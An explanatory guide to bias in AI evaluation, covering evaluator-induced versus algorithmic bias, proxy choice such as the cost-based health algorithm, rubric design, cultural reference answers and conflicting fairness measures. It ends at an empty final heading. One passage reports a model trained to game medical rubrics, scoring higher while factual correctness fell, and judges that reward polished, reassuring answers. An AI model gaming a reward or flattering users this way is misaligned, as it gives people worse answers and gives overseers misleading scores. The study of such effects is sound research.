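# Finding and Reducing Bias in AI Evaluation, from Design to Deployment

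## What an AI evaluation pipeline is and where bias enters it

An AI evaluation tests how well an AI system does a job. People collect test cases, run the system on them, score what it produces and combine the scores into a single figure. Someone then uses the figure to decide whether to release, buy, change or withdraw the system. This chain, from test cases to decision, is the evaluation pipeline. Many evaluations also test whether a system works equally well for different people, usually by measuring a group gap, which is the difference between two groups in average score or error rate. A group gap can arise because the system really does serve one group worse, but it can also arise from the scoring.

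### A health chatbot and two groups of patients

*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that asks patients with depression about their medical history and then recommends an antidepressant. In tests, a language model played the patients. Their medical facts came from statistics of real health records, and how they talked depended on their health literacy, meaning how well a person understands and uses health information. One patient might mention "my morning pill for my nerves", while another, possibly on the same treatment, might report taking 20 mg of fluoxetine for generalized anxiety disorder.

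The wording matters because this chatbot has to match each phrase to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary. A search step returns several candidate entries, a language model picks one, and only that one is passed to the component that recommends a drug. If the model picks the wrong entry, the component makes its recommendation without the right one, even if the search returned it.

In a simplified version of the test, a hospital wants to know whether the chatbot's replies, scored from 1 to 5, are as good for patients with limited health literacy as for those with proficient health literacy. The pipeline has five steps.

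1. **Test items.** The team writes conversations in pairs, with the same medical facts told in two ways.
2. **Outputs.** The chatbot, which is the system under assessment, replies to each one.
3. **Scores.** An evaluator reads each reply and scores it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A human evaluator is a rater; an AI model that does the same work, usually a language model, is a judge.
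4. **Summary figure.** The team averages the scores for each group and subtracts one average from the other.
5. **Decision.** The hospital adopts the chatbot, or sends it back.

Steps 3 and 4 can be more complex than this. In *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for judges, each judge scores each criterion in a separate call, so three judges and five criteria produce fifteen verdicts on one reply. The user chooses the rule for combining them. Evaluators can also be used earlier in the pipeline. Shawon and colleagues had two human annotators and a judge check whether the simulated patients stated their medical facts correctly.

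Other publications divide the pipeline differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened draft guidance to public comment until the end of March 2026 with a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's three stages as defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), who tried to test consumer health chatbots from outside the companies that make them, list five linked stages in *Testing the Black Box*. One that is easy to forget is getting access to the system as ordinary users meet it, since a programming interface may lack the account memory or safety layers of the public website. Another is repeating the test, since companies change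 their models without notice.

### Bias and noise

A score can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise is random error, as when a rater gives the same reply a 4 on Monday and a 3 on Thursday, or the chatbot happens to word its advice badly once. These errors go in both directions, so they tend to cancel out over many replies. Bias is systematic error. It shifts scores in the same direction whenever the same conditions recur, so it doesn't cancel out.

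More data reduces random error but not bias. If individual scores scatter around their average with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the mean of *n* independent scores is σ/√*n*. When σ is one point, 100 scores give a standard error of 0.1 and 10,000 scores give 0.01. But if the evaluator marks replies to one group 0.3 points too low, that group's average is still 0.3 points too low with 10,000 scores, and the hospital has a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of public rankings of language models, whose operators tend to respond to doubts about reliability by running more comparisons.

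Adding evaluators works better than adding items, but only when the evaluators' errors offset one another. If ten judges all prefer long answers, they will agree with each other, and their combined scores will still favor long answers.

### Two sources of systematic error

Algorithmic bias is systematic error in a model's behaviour that affects some groups or kinds of case more than others. Evaluator-induced bias is systematic error in the scores that comes from the evaluator or the scoring procedure rather than from what is being scored. *Evaluating Digital Inclusiveness of Digital Agri-Food Tools Using Large Language Models* (Pewinya, Iglésias Martins and Garcia, 2026) pairs the two in a comparison of experts and language models as scorers of digital tools for farmers. It lists inconsistent scoring and subjective interpretation among the weaknesses of expert review, so the human experts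 in that study are not a neutral baseline.

A simple model shows how the two combine. For a reply to a user in group *g*:

$$y = q + s + b_g + e$$

Here *y* is the observed score and *q* is the true quality of the reply. The evaluator's severity, *s*, is a constant tendency to score all items lower than other evaluators do, so it is negative for a strict evaluator. The term *b_g* is the evaluator's additional error for group *g*, and *e* is noise that averages zero. Algorithmic bias is part of *q*, as lower true quality for one group, so it has no separate term.

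If the same evaluator scores many replies to groups A and B, the noise averages out, *s* drops out of the subtraction, and what remains is

$$\bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_B \approx (\bar{q}_A - \bar{q}_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

The first bracket comes from the system and the second from the evaluator. Evaluator-induced bias can hide a real gap just as easily as it can create a false one. In an invented example for the hospital, true quality averages 4.0 for proficient patients and 3.6 for patients with limited literacy. The judge is strict (*s* = −0.5) and marks replies to the second group down by a further 0.3. The observed averages are 3.5 and 2.8, so the hospital sees a gap of 0.7 when the real gap is 0.4. If the judge is equally strict but marks the second group *up* by 0.4, both averages are 3.5, and the chatbot appears to serve both groups equally well even though it serves one worse.

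The scores alone are not enough to determine the split in either case, because the equation has one known quantity and two unknowns. Separating the unknowns requires outside information, such as trusted scores for some of the same replies.

Severity doesn't change the gap in this calculation, provided the same evaluator scored both groups. If a strict rater scored all of group B and a lenient one scored all of group A, the difference in severity would be added to the gap. Severity can also affect the decision based on the scores. If the hospital requires an average of at least 3.3 in every group, the true averages of 4.0 and 3.6 both pass. A judge that scores every answer half a point too low reduces them to 3.5 and 3.1, so the chatbot passes for one group and fails for the other, even though the judge treated both groups alike.

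The model is a simplification, and psychometrics, the science of measurement by tests, has a more exact relative of it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use the many-facet Rasch model to study how language models rate hateful comments. It predicts the odds that an evaluator picks one category on the scale over the category just below:

$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \beta_{jm}$$

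The terms are the hatefulness of comment *n* (θ), the difficulty of survey question *i* (δ), the severity of evaluator *j* (α), the threshold for category *k* (τ), and an adjustment for evaluator *j* when the comment targets group *m* (β). θ corresponds to *q*, α to *s* and β to *b_g*, except that the Rasch model subtracts severity, so a strict evaluator's value is positive. Because higher scores mean more hateful, a severe evaluator is one who is slow to call a comment hateful.

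The extra apparatus is needed because the step from 2 to 3 on a rating scale may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Katoch and colleagues warn that treating such scores as evenly spaced distorts the estimates. The additive version is good enough for reasoning about where a gap comes from, but less suitable for estimating one. The equation has the same form for any kind of evaluator. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the same Rasch equation first to human evaluators and then to language models.

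The equations above have no term for halo, where a good impression on one criterion influences the scores on others, or for changes in scoring between versions of a judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, checks for both, as well as for severity.

### How the label depends on the role

According to Sachdeva and Boudol, language models now serve in evaluation as examinees, judges of other models' outputs, and raters of text that people wrote (a broader sense of "rater" than the one above). Whether a flaw counts as algorithmic or evaluator-induced depends on the model's role.

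Suppose a language model has learned to treat technical vocabulary as a sign of good sense. When a hospital uses it in a patient chatbot, it gives less weight to what plain-spoken patients say and offers them less thorough advice, which is algorithmic bias. The hospital then uses the same model to judge a competing chatbot that answers patients with limited literacy in plain words. The judge marks those replies down for their plainness, which is evaluator-induced bias. The model hasn't changed, but its flaw has moved from *q* to *b_g* in the equation.

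A judge model may have the same flaw as the system it scores. Gorijavolu and colleagues point out that a model whose training favoured polished, agreeable answers may also give such answers high marks. Such a judge would then give a good score to a chatbot that reassures a patient who plays down chest pain, when that reply should score very badly. Shawon and colleagues used a judge from a different developer than the model that ran the chatbot and the simulated patients. This probably lowers the risk of a shared flaw but can't rule one out, since developers train on overlapping data with similar aims. Judges also have documented biases of their own, such as favouring longer answers.

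Evaluator-induced bias can also become algorithmic bias when a model learns from human scores. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives a hypothetical example of two colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other builds a model to predict which job applicants are suitable, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. It also performs worse for women, but adding more women to the data doesn't help because their ratings have the same bias.

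### Stages of the lifecycle

The two colleagues saw the same symptom but needed different fixes because the faults had entered at different points. This is the main reason to divide a system's life into stages. Much of the vocabulary comes from Suresh and Guttag's framework, which names seven sources of harm and ties them to the steps of building and using a machine-learning model. The table arranges six of the seven under five broad stages.

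| Stage | Typical shortcoming | Suresh and Guttag's term |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | The team settles for a stand-in that is easy to record, such as "a doctor diagnosed the illness" for "the patient has the illness", though doctors miss the illness more often in some groups. | Measurement bias |
| Data | The sample contains too few people of some kind for the model to learn from. | Representation bias |
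| Development | One model serves groups in whom the same signs mean different things, or the training objective favours the common cases. | Aggregation bias, learning bias |
| Validation | The test data do not resemble the people who will use the system, or a single average covers everyone. | Evaluation bias |
| Deployment | People use the system for a job its makers never tested, as when courts use a prediction of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence. | Deployment bias |

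The seventh source, historical bias, does not belong to any single stage. It arises when the data accurately record an unfair world. The number of stages is a matter of convenience. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) uses seven, listing the pre-training and fine-tuning of generative models separately.

Suresh and Guttag use "evaluation bias" to mean a fault in the test data or in the choice of metric, rather than bias introduced by an evaluator. Their example is face analysis, where images of dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of one common benchmark and 4.4% of another. A program that failed on every one of those images and got all the others right would still score 92.6% on the first benchmark and 95.6% on the second. The scorer doesn't cause this bias, because scoring here only means comparing an output with a label. A chatbot's free-text reply has no such label, so a rater or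 a judge has to assess it and can introduce a second kind of error. Their 2021 framework covers prejudiced annotators under measurement bias.

The meaning of "algorithmic bias" also varies. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, use it only for uneven errors that result from design choices such as a model's architecture, and treat representation and measurement bias as separate. The wider sense, systematic error in behaviour whatever the cause, suits evaluators better because they see the behaviour first and may never find the cause.

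An evaluation also has its own lifecycle. Someone defines what the score should measure, collects the items, builds or hires the evaluator, checks it, and uses the score. Every shortcoming in the table can therefore occur in the evaluation too.

### Bias relative to a goal

All of this assumes that replies have a true quality, *q*, but that quality may depend on the purpose of the reply. Maghool and Ceravolo argue that bias has meaning only relative to defined goals or references, so what looks like bias in one setting may be deliberate adaptation in another.

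Suppose the chatbot gives patients with limited literacy shorter replies in simpler words. If the hospital's goal is that every patient receives the same information, those replies fall short. If the goal is that every patient knows what to do next, the short replies may be better, and sending everyone the long version would fail. The gap in *q* can therefore change sign with the goal, even when the replies stay the same. People with different interests can also want different goals. In Suresh and Guttag's example of automated loan approval, applicants worry that people who would have repaid will be refused, while lenders worry about approving people who won't repay.

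Once someone has set a system's goal, whether the system falls short of it for one group is a factual question, though the goal itself is open to criticism. Before scoring starts, the evaluator has to write down what the system is for, who decided that, which groups the evaluation will compare, and which differences in treatment count as errors. Gorijavolu and colleagues make this last judgement a separate stage, because a difference between the answers two users receive may be harmless personalisation or may endanger one of them. The choice of groups matters just as much, since a pattern in the overall figures can shrink or even reverse when the evaluator splits the data differently.

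The rubric then has to match the written goal. If the hospital wants patients to understand their next step but the rubric rewards completeness, a judge that follows the rubric will mark down short, plain replies. The scoring procedure then produces evaluator-induced bias even though the judge isn't prejudiced. The goal should also be set before anyone sees the scores, because an evaluator who picks it afterward can usually find one under which the gap disappears.

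## Deciding what to measure and what counts as correct

A goal such as "find the patients who need extra care" is too vague to score. Someone has to decide what need means, which records show it and which answer to treat as correct. Psychometricians use the word "construct" for a quality such as need for care, suitability for a job or the helpfulness of an answer. Evaluators can rarely observe a construct directly, so they record a proxy, which is easier to observe and should correlate with the construct. When they check a system's outputs against the proxy, the proxy becomes the reference standard. If the proxy is wrong for one group, the evaluation is biased before anyone runs a model.

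### From a vague word to a score

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) divides measurement into four levels, borrowed from the social sciences. The background concept is everything people mean by a word like "helpful". The systematised concept is one explicit definition. The instrument is the test or rubric that applies that definition, and the measurements are the scores. Many benchmark designers skip the explicit definition. In a review the paper cites, more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none, and a little under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured the right thing.

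Raters can score responses without a definition of what they are measuring, so a missing definition is easy to overlook. If nobody tells a rater whether "helpful" means medically correct, thorough or easy to act on, the rater will pick one meaning, and the next rater may pick another. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) recommends writing a "concept spec" that breaks the concept into observable parts, which evaluators can then use to write instructions for a judge.

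*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the usual validity checks. Content validity means the test covers the whole construct, not just the part that is easy to measure. Criterion validity means the score tracks some outside measure of the construct. Convergent and discriminant evidence means the score correlates with related measures and not with unrelated ones. A proxy can pass all of these checks for a whole population and still fail for one group within it.

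### Predicted cost as a stand-in for illness

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. Places are scarce, so many health systems use commercial algorithms to rank patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

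Cost was a reasonable choice. Insurers have good data on it, sicker people generally cost more, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. An industry review also evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, as well as the patients' health records, a combination outsiders rarely get. They tested calibration, which requires that patients with the same risk score *R* have the same average outcome *Y* in both groups.

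$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

They ran the test with cost as *Y*, and then again with health.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Costs were roughly equal for Black and White patients with the same score, so the algorithm was fair by the manufacturer's own measure. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at the cut-off had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed worse hypertension, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients.

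This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the likely causes are other barriers, such as transport, time off work, and how doctors and Black patients interact.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

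They then trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only the target.

| Target of prediction | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

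Changing the target made the algorithm a few points less accurate at predicting spending but nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a target that combined health with cost, while keeping the data and the rest of the training the same, cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

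### Why accuracy could not reveal the bias

Suppose *h* is a patient's true need and *c* is the recorded cost on the same scale, with *c* = *h* − *d_g*, where *d_g* is the care that people in group *g* need but don't get. A perfect cost model gives every patient the score *r* = *c*. Measured against cost, its error is zero in both groups. But true need is *r* + *d_g*, so among patients with the same score

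$$E[h \mid r, \text{Black}] - E[h \mid r, \text{White}] = d_{\text{Black}} - d_{\text{White}}$$

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the model, so a better algorithm would reproduce the gap more faithfully. Reporting accuracy separately by race wouldn't help either, because accuracy would be perfect for both groups.

Auditing against cost can even flag the better model as biased, because a model that predicted true need would overestimate Black patients' recorded costs by more than White patients'.

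*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a well-measured stand-in. That is probably true of a check on the whole population, but less so of a check within each group. The researchers found the $1,801 difference by comparing the costs of equally sick Black and White patients, which is itself a validity check.

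### Choosing a reference standard

The evaluator can look for this kind of fault before testing any model.

1. State the construct precisely enough for someone to disagree with it. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, use a template of eight fields that cover who uses the system, what quality is at stake and what each test item must contain. They tried it with school social workers who ask a chatbot for questions to discuss with teachers. Under their definition, a model that writes good questions identifies the people involved and the writer's observations and interpretations, and asks for clarification until it has enough detail.
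2. List several candidate proxies, including some that would require new data. Otherwise the most convenient column in the database wins by default.
3. Ask for whom each proxy fails. This takes some knowledge of how an entry gets into the record, and of who tends to be missing from it.
4. Check the same cases against at least two standards that fail for different reasons. Costs and diagnoses both depend on how readily doctors investigate, so they can agree and both be wrong. A blood-pressure reading depends on this less. The comparison can be cheap: *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* used 1,024 records, 3% of the available data, to compare the same three targets that Obermeyer and colleagues had tried.
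5. Ask domain experts and affected people to review the definition and the rubric. Six social workers revised the template for Truong and colleagues until they all agreed, and in doing so found missing factors and ambiguous categories. Teachers, who would have to answer the chatbot's questions, might well have found different ones.

The table applies steps 2 to 4 to some common constructs. Obermeyer and colleagues point to the same problem in hiring and policing. The second standards for hiring and policing are suggestions.

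| Construct | Convenient proxy | For whom it fails | A second standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs care | Medical costs | People who get less care for the same illness | Laboratory results |
| Good candidate | Supervisors' ratings of past hires | People whom supervisors underrate (and those never hired have no rating at all) | A work sample, scored without names |
| Likely to commit a crime | Arrests | People in heavily policed areas | Surveys of victims |
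| Helpful answer | Number of rubric items covered | People who need a short, plain answer | Whether the user can say what to do next |

A laboratory result can be a biased reference standard. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* describes the correction for ethnicity that UK clinicians historically applied when estimating kidney function. Critics questioned the correction because it could change the estimates for Black patients, and therefore their referrals to specialists and eligibility for a transplant. An evaluator who used the corrected values as the reference standard would have built the correction into every score.

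### Rubrics that reward the wrong things

A free-text answer can't be checked against a record such as a bill or a diagnosis, so the rubric serves as the reference standard. The rubric's faults add to any errors that individual raters make.

Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified the rubric items for 500 prompts. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while checks for correctness and for things to avoid carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%.

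The same researchers trained a small language model to score well on medical rubrics of this kind. Three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The judges' preferences aren't a definitive measure of quality, and training exploits a rubric's flaws much more than ordinary use does. Still, the same imbalance toward completeness could distort a comparison between groups if one group needs shorter replies.

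Weighting criteria by severity can keep minor strengths from hiding serious faults. In *WHBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about women's health, an answer loses five points for failing a safety criterion but only one for a formatting fault, so good layout can't make up for dangerous advice. The expert-written reference answers averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for typical model outputs, so a rubric that rewarded only coverage would probably give practising clinicians low scores.

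Google Research found that raters agreed more when answering precise yes/no questions than when using rating scales. But a yes/no question that bundles several requirements can't give partial credit. If it asks for "all of the following," a response that meets four out of five requirements gets nothing, and if it asks for "at least one of the following," a response that meets only one gets full marks.

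Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such bundles in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with 1,135 physician-written criteria. Each part got an equal share of the points, and the same grader then rescored the same answers. In the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" bundles lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all" bundles raised them by about 19. When two common graders scored six models on the whole benchmark, the net change was under three points and the ranking stayed the same. Bundling therefore matters more for a pass mark than for a ranking. Splitting isn't always right, since the physician who wrote a criterion may have meant to accept any one of several treatments.

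Evaluators can also check a rubric against a second standard. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the same 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines, using a language model and some manual checks. After excluding 150 criteria as non-clinical, it found that guidelines supported 881 of the remaining 985 and contradicted 28. For another 67, the guideline contained nothing relevant, and for 9 it noted a lack of evidence or consensus. Experts who want to review the rubric can start with the 104 criteria that the guidelines did not support.

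### Reference answers from one culture

Some answers are right in one place and wrong in another. In taarof, a Persian custom of ritual politeness, a taxi driver might, for example, say the ride is free, and the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested language models on 450 role-play scenarios. The expected responses came from academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed them.

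A general-purpose politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's answers as polite or somewhat polite. In scenarios that called for taarof, only 41.7% of the model's answers met Persian expectations. An evaluator who relied on the classifier would have wrongly concluded that the model usually met those expectations.

Human raters from elsewhere might not have noticed this. Native speakers gave the expected response to the taarof scenarios 81.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for heritage speakers of Persian and 42.3% for non-Iranians, who scored about the same as the best model. Each group had only 11 people, so these figures are rough. The native speakers' score suggests that a single "Persian norm" is a simplification and that 100% is the wrong target for a model.

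Medical norms also vary by place. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises a 2025 critique of HealthBench by Mutisya and colleagues, who objected that it makes Western clinical assumptions, neglects tropical diseases and relies on expert opinion over stronger evidence. They proposed criteria based on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines but didn't run an evaluation, so the critique doesn't show how much the new criteria would change scores.

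*ClinConsensus* (2026) built a local benchmark with 2,500 cases from Chinese clinical practice and 30 criteria for each. Its scores aren't directly comparable with HealthBench's, because it gives no credit to an answer that covers too few criteria, whereas HealthBench lets strengths offset weaknesses. To isolate the effect of local norms, an evaluator would have to score the same answers with the same rule and change only the criteria.

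### If no standard is unbiased

Lockwood (2026) argues in *Equity Bias* that no AI system can be neutral, because all knowledge comes from some standpoint, and that calling a system neutral hides whose assumptions it encodes. Lockwood proposes making those assumptions visible, bringing in more perspectives and giving affected communities the power to contest them.

This is a fair description of reference standards, since costs, diagnoses and physicians' rubrics all come from particular institutions with particular habits. But Lockwood also cites a finding that diagnostic tools misdiagnosed women with liver disease at twice the rate of men. Counting misdiagnoses requires a standard for the correct diagnosis, and the one used here, though presumably imperfect, was good enough to reveal the disparity.

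Often it's enough to know which way a standard errs. A count of chronic conditions misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. If that happens more often to Black patients, the difference between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions is a lower limit on the real gap. If a gap between groups has the same sign under two standards with different faults, it is harder to attribute to either fault. If the sign changes, the evaluator should report both results, because the finding depends on the choice of standard.

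Some tests for bias don't need a correct answer. In a swap test, the evaluator scores the same item twice with one irrelevant feature changed, such as a name or a dialect. If the scores differ systematically, that feature is affecting them, whatever the right score was. But a swap test can't detect an error that affects both versions equally, such as a rubric that undervalues plain answers from everyone.

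None of these methods can determine what the system is for. If the hospital's only aim had been to cut spending, predicted cost would have been a much more defensible target, and people would have had to object to the aim itself. Patients can raise that objection only if someone tells them what the target is.

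## Building a test that can show differences between groups

Once a team has a reference standard, it has to decide which groups to compare, how to measure the gap between them and how many cases to collect. These decisions affect one another because dividing the cases into more groups leaves fewer in each, and some measures use only a fraction of the cases.

### Choosing the groups

A good way to choose groups is to start with how the system could fail someone. The hospital's chatbot has to match patients' own words to a medical vocabulary, so health literacy is an obvious way to divide patients, and first language and age are reasonable for the same reason. Sex and ethnic group are usually worth including even when nobody has a specific reason to expect a difference. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide for medical researchers, treats them as a standard check where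 samples are large enough and the data represent the people the model is for. That condition is sensible, but it can become an excuse, because a team that collects few records from a group will never have to report on it.

The team also has to set the boundaries between groups. Comparing patients over and under 65 may miss a problem that starts at 80. The team should put the cut-offs in the written plan, along with the goal, before anyone sees the scores, and label any findings outside that plan as exploratory.

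### Three measures of a gap

Suppose the system gives each person a yes/no result, *Ŷ*, such as "needs extra care". *Y* is the right answer according to the reference standard, *A* is the person's group, and *S* is the probability score behind the result, if the system produces one.

| Measure | Condition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b)$ | Does the system pick the same share of each group? |
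| Equal error rates | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | Among people with the same right answer, is a wrong result equally likely in both groups? |
| Calibration within groups | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = s$ for every group and score | Does a score of 30% mean a 30% chance, whoever gets it? |

Evaluators can check selection-rate parity, also known as statistical or demographic parity, even when nobody knows the right answers, because it needs no reference standard. They report it as a difference or a ratio. The "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice flags a ratio below 0.8. The difference and the ratio can lead to different conclusions. For example, selection rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point but have a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 90% and 80% differ by ten points but have a ratio of about 0.89, which the rule does not flag.

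Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could satisfy this measure by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. If repayment rates differ between the groups, even a perfect prediction of who will repay fails the test. They proposed equal error rates instead, which they called "equalized odds". Their weaker version, "equal opportunity", covers only people with the good outcome, so those who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in each group.

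Calibration within groups is stricter than the check in the audit of the medical-cost algorithm because it also requires the score to equal the true probability. For yes/no results, the nearest equivalent is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct.

A system that can't tell cases apart may still look fair. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) asked AI models to score versions of invented résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. On two of the three résumés, Grok 3 gave every race and gender group the same average score as a version with no name. But when Webster asked it to score candidates for a human-resources job, it gave 92 to a human-resources manager, 92 to a call-centre manager with a graphic design degree and 89 to a finance manager. GPT-4o gave the same three people 83, 61 and 24. A test therefore needs items of clearly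 different quality as well as matched ones. Webster had three recruiters confirm that the résumés ranged from strong to weak.

### Why the measures conflict

A hypothetical diagnostic system works equally well in two groups of 1,000 people each. In both, it detects 80% of people who have a condition (a true-positive rate, or TPR, of 0.8) and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't (a false-positive rate, or FPR, of 0.1). Half of group A has the condition, but only a fifth of group B does.

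| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 200 |
| Correct positive results | 400 | 160 |
| False positive results | 50 | 80 |
| All positive results | 450 | 240 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 89% | 67% |

The error rates are identical, but a positive result is much less trustworthy in group B because it has fewer ill people to flag correctly and more healthy people to flag by mistake. The selection rates also differ, at 45% in group A and 24% in group B.

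Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation, where *p* is the base rate, the share of a group with *Y* = 1:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

If two groups have different base rates and an imperfect system has the same PPV and TPR in both, its FPR must differ between them. In the example, raising group B's PPV to 89% while still catching 80% of cases would require cutting its FPR from 10% to 2.5%. A healthy person in group A would then be four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B.

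Chouldechova used this relation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Both findings were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and with those base rates, equal PPV and equal TPR would make the FPR 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

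Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their three criteria are calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people who have the predicted outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even coming close on all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, whether by an algorithm or a panel of doctors.

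Moving the cut-off doesn't close the gap in error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap remained at every cut-off. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial workaround, requiring calibration of the scores but equal error rates only for the yes/no results. But by Chouldechova's equation, a positive result would still be correct more often in the group with the higher base rate.

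The evaluator therefore has to choose, and the best guide is what happens to people after the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. These are starting points, since false positives also matter in screening if the second look is a painful biopsy.

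Base rates also depend on the reference standard. If a dataset uses arrests as a proxy for reoffending, part of the conflict may come from that proxy.

### Whether non-specialists understand the measures

Choosing a measure means deciding whose errors matter most, which is a good reason to involve the people affected. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether those people understand the measures they are choosing between. They built FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests job vacancies to 10,000 made-up candidates. It compares the selection rates of groups, both as a difference and as a ratio. For individuals, it measures whether similar candidates get the same result and whether a candidate's result would change if, say, their gender did. It combines all four measures in a weighted overall score.

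The participants, 35 human-resources staff and 35 job seekers, were asked to name the group that fared worst on an attribute of their choice. Of the 70, 42 were right, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female". Scores on a test of understanding were low, with a median of 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Time spent on the task predicted who found the worst-off group, but test scores didn't. Participants who already knew fairness measures felt that they understood the tool better, but they scored little better on the test. Human-resources staff and job seekers performed about equally well.

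The test of understanding was mostly about the dashboard's own overall score, with only 16% of the marks for defining the measures, and participants spent about 17 minutes on the tasks. The low marks may therefore reflect an unfamiliar tool as much as difficulty with fairness measures. The study also left out error rates and calibration, so it doesn't show whether people would follow the COMPAS dispute. Specialists make mistakes with these measures too. Verheyden and colleagues remark in passing that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, but by their own definition a low ratio does. Plain counts, such as "the system missed 10 of 100 ill patients in one group and 15 of 100 in the other", are probably safer than the name of a measure.

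### How many cases to collect

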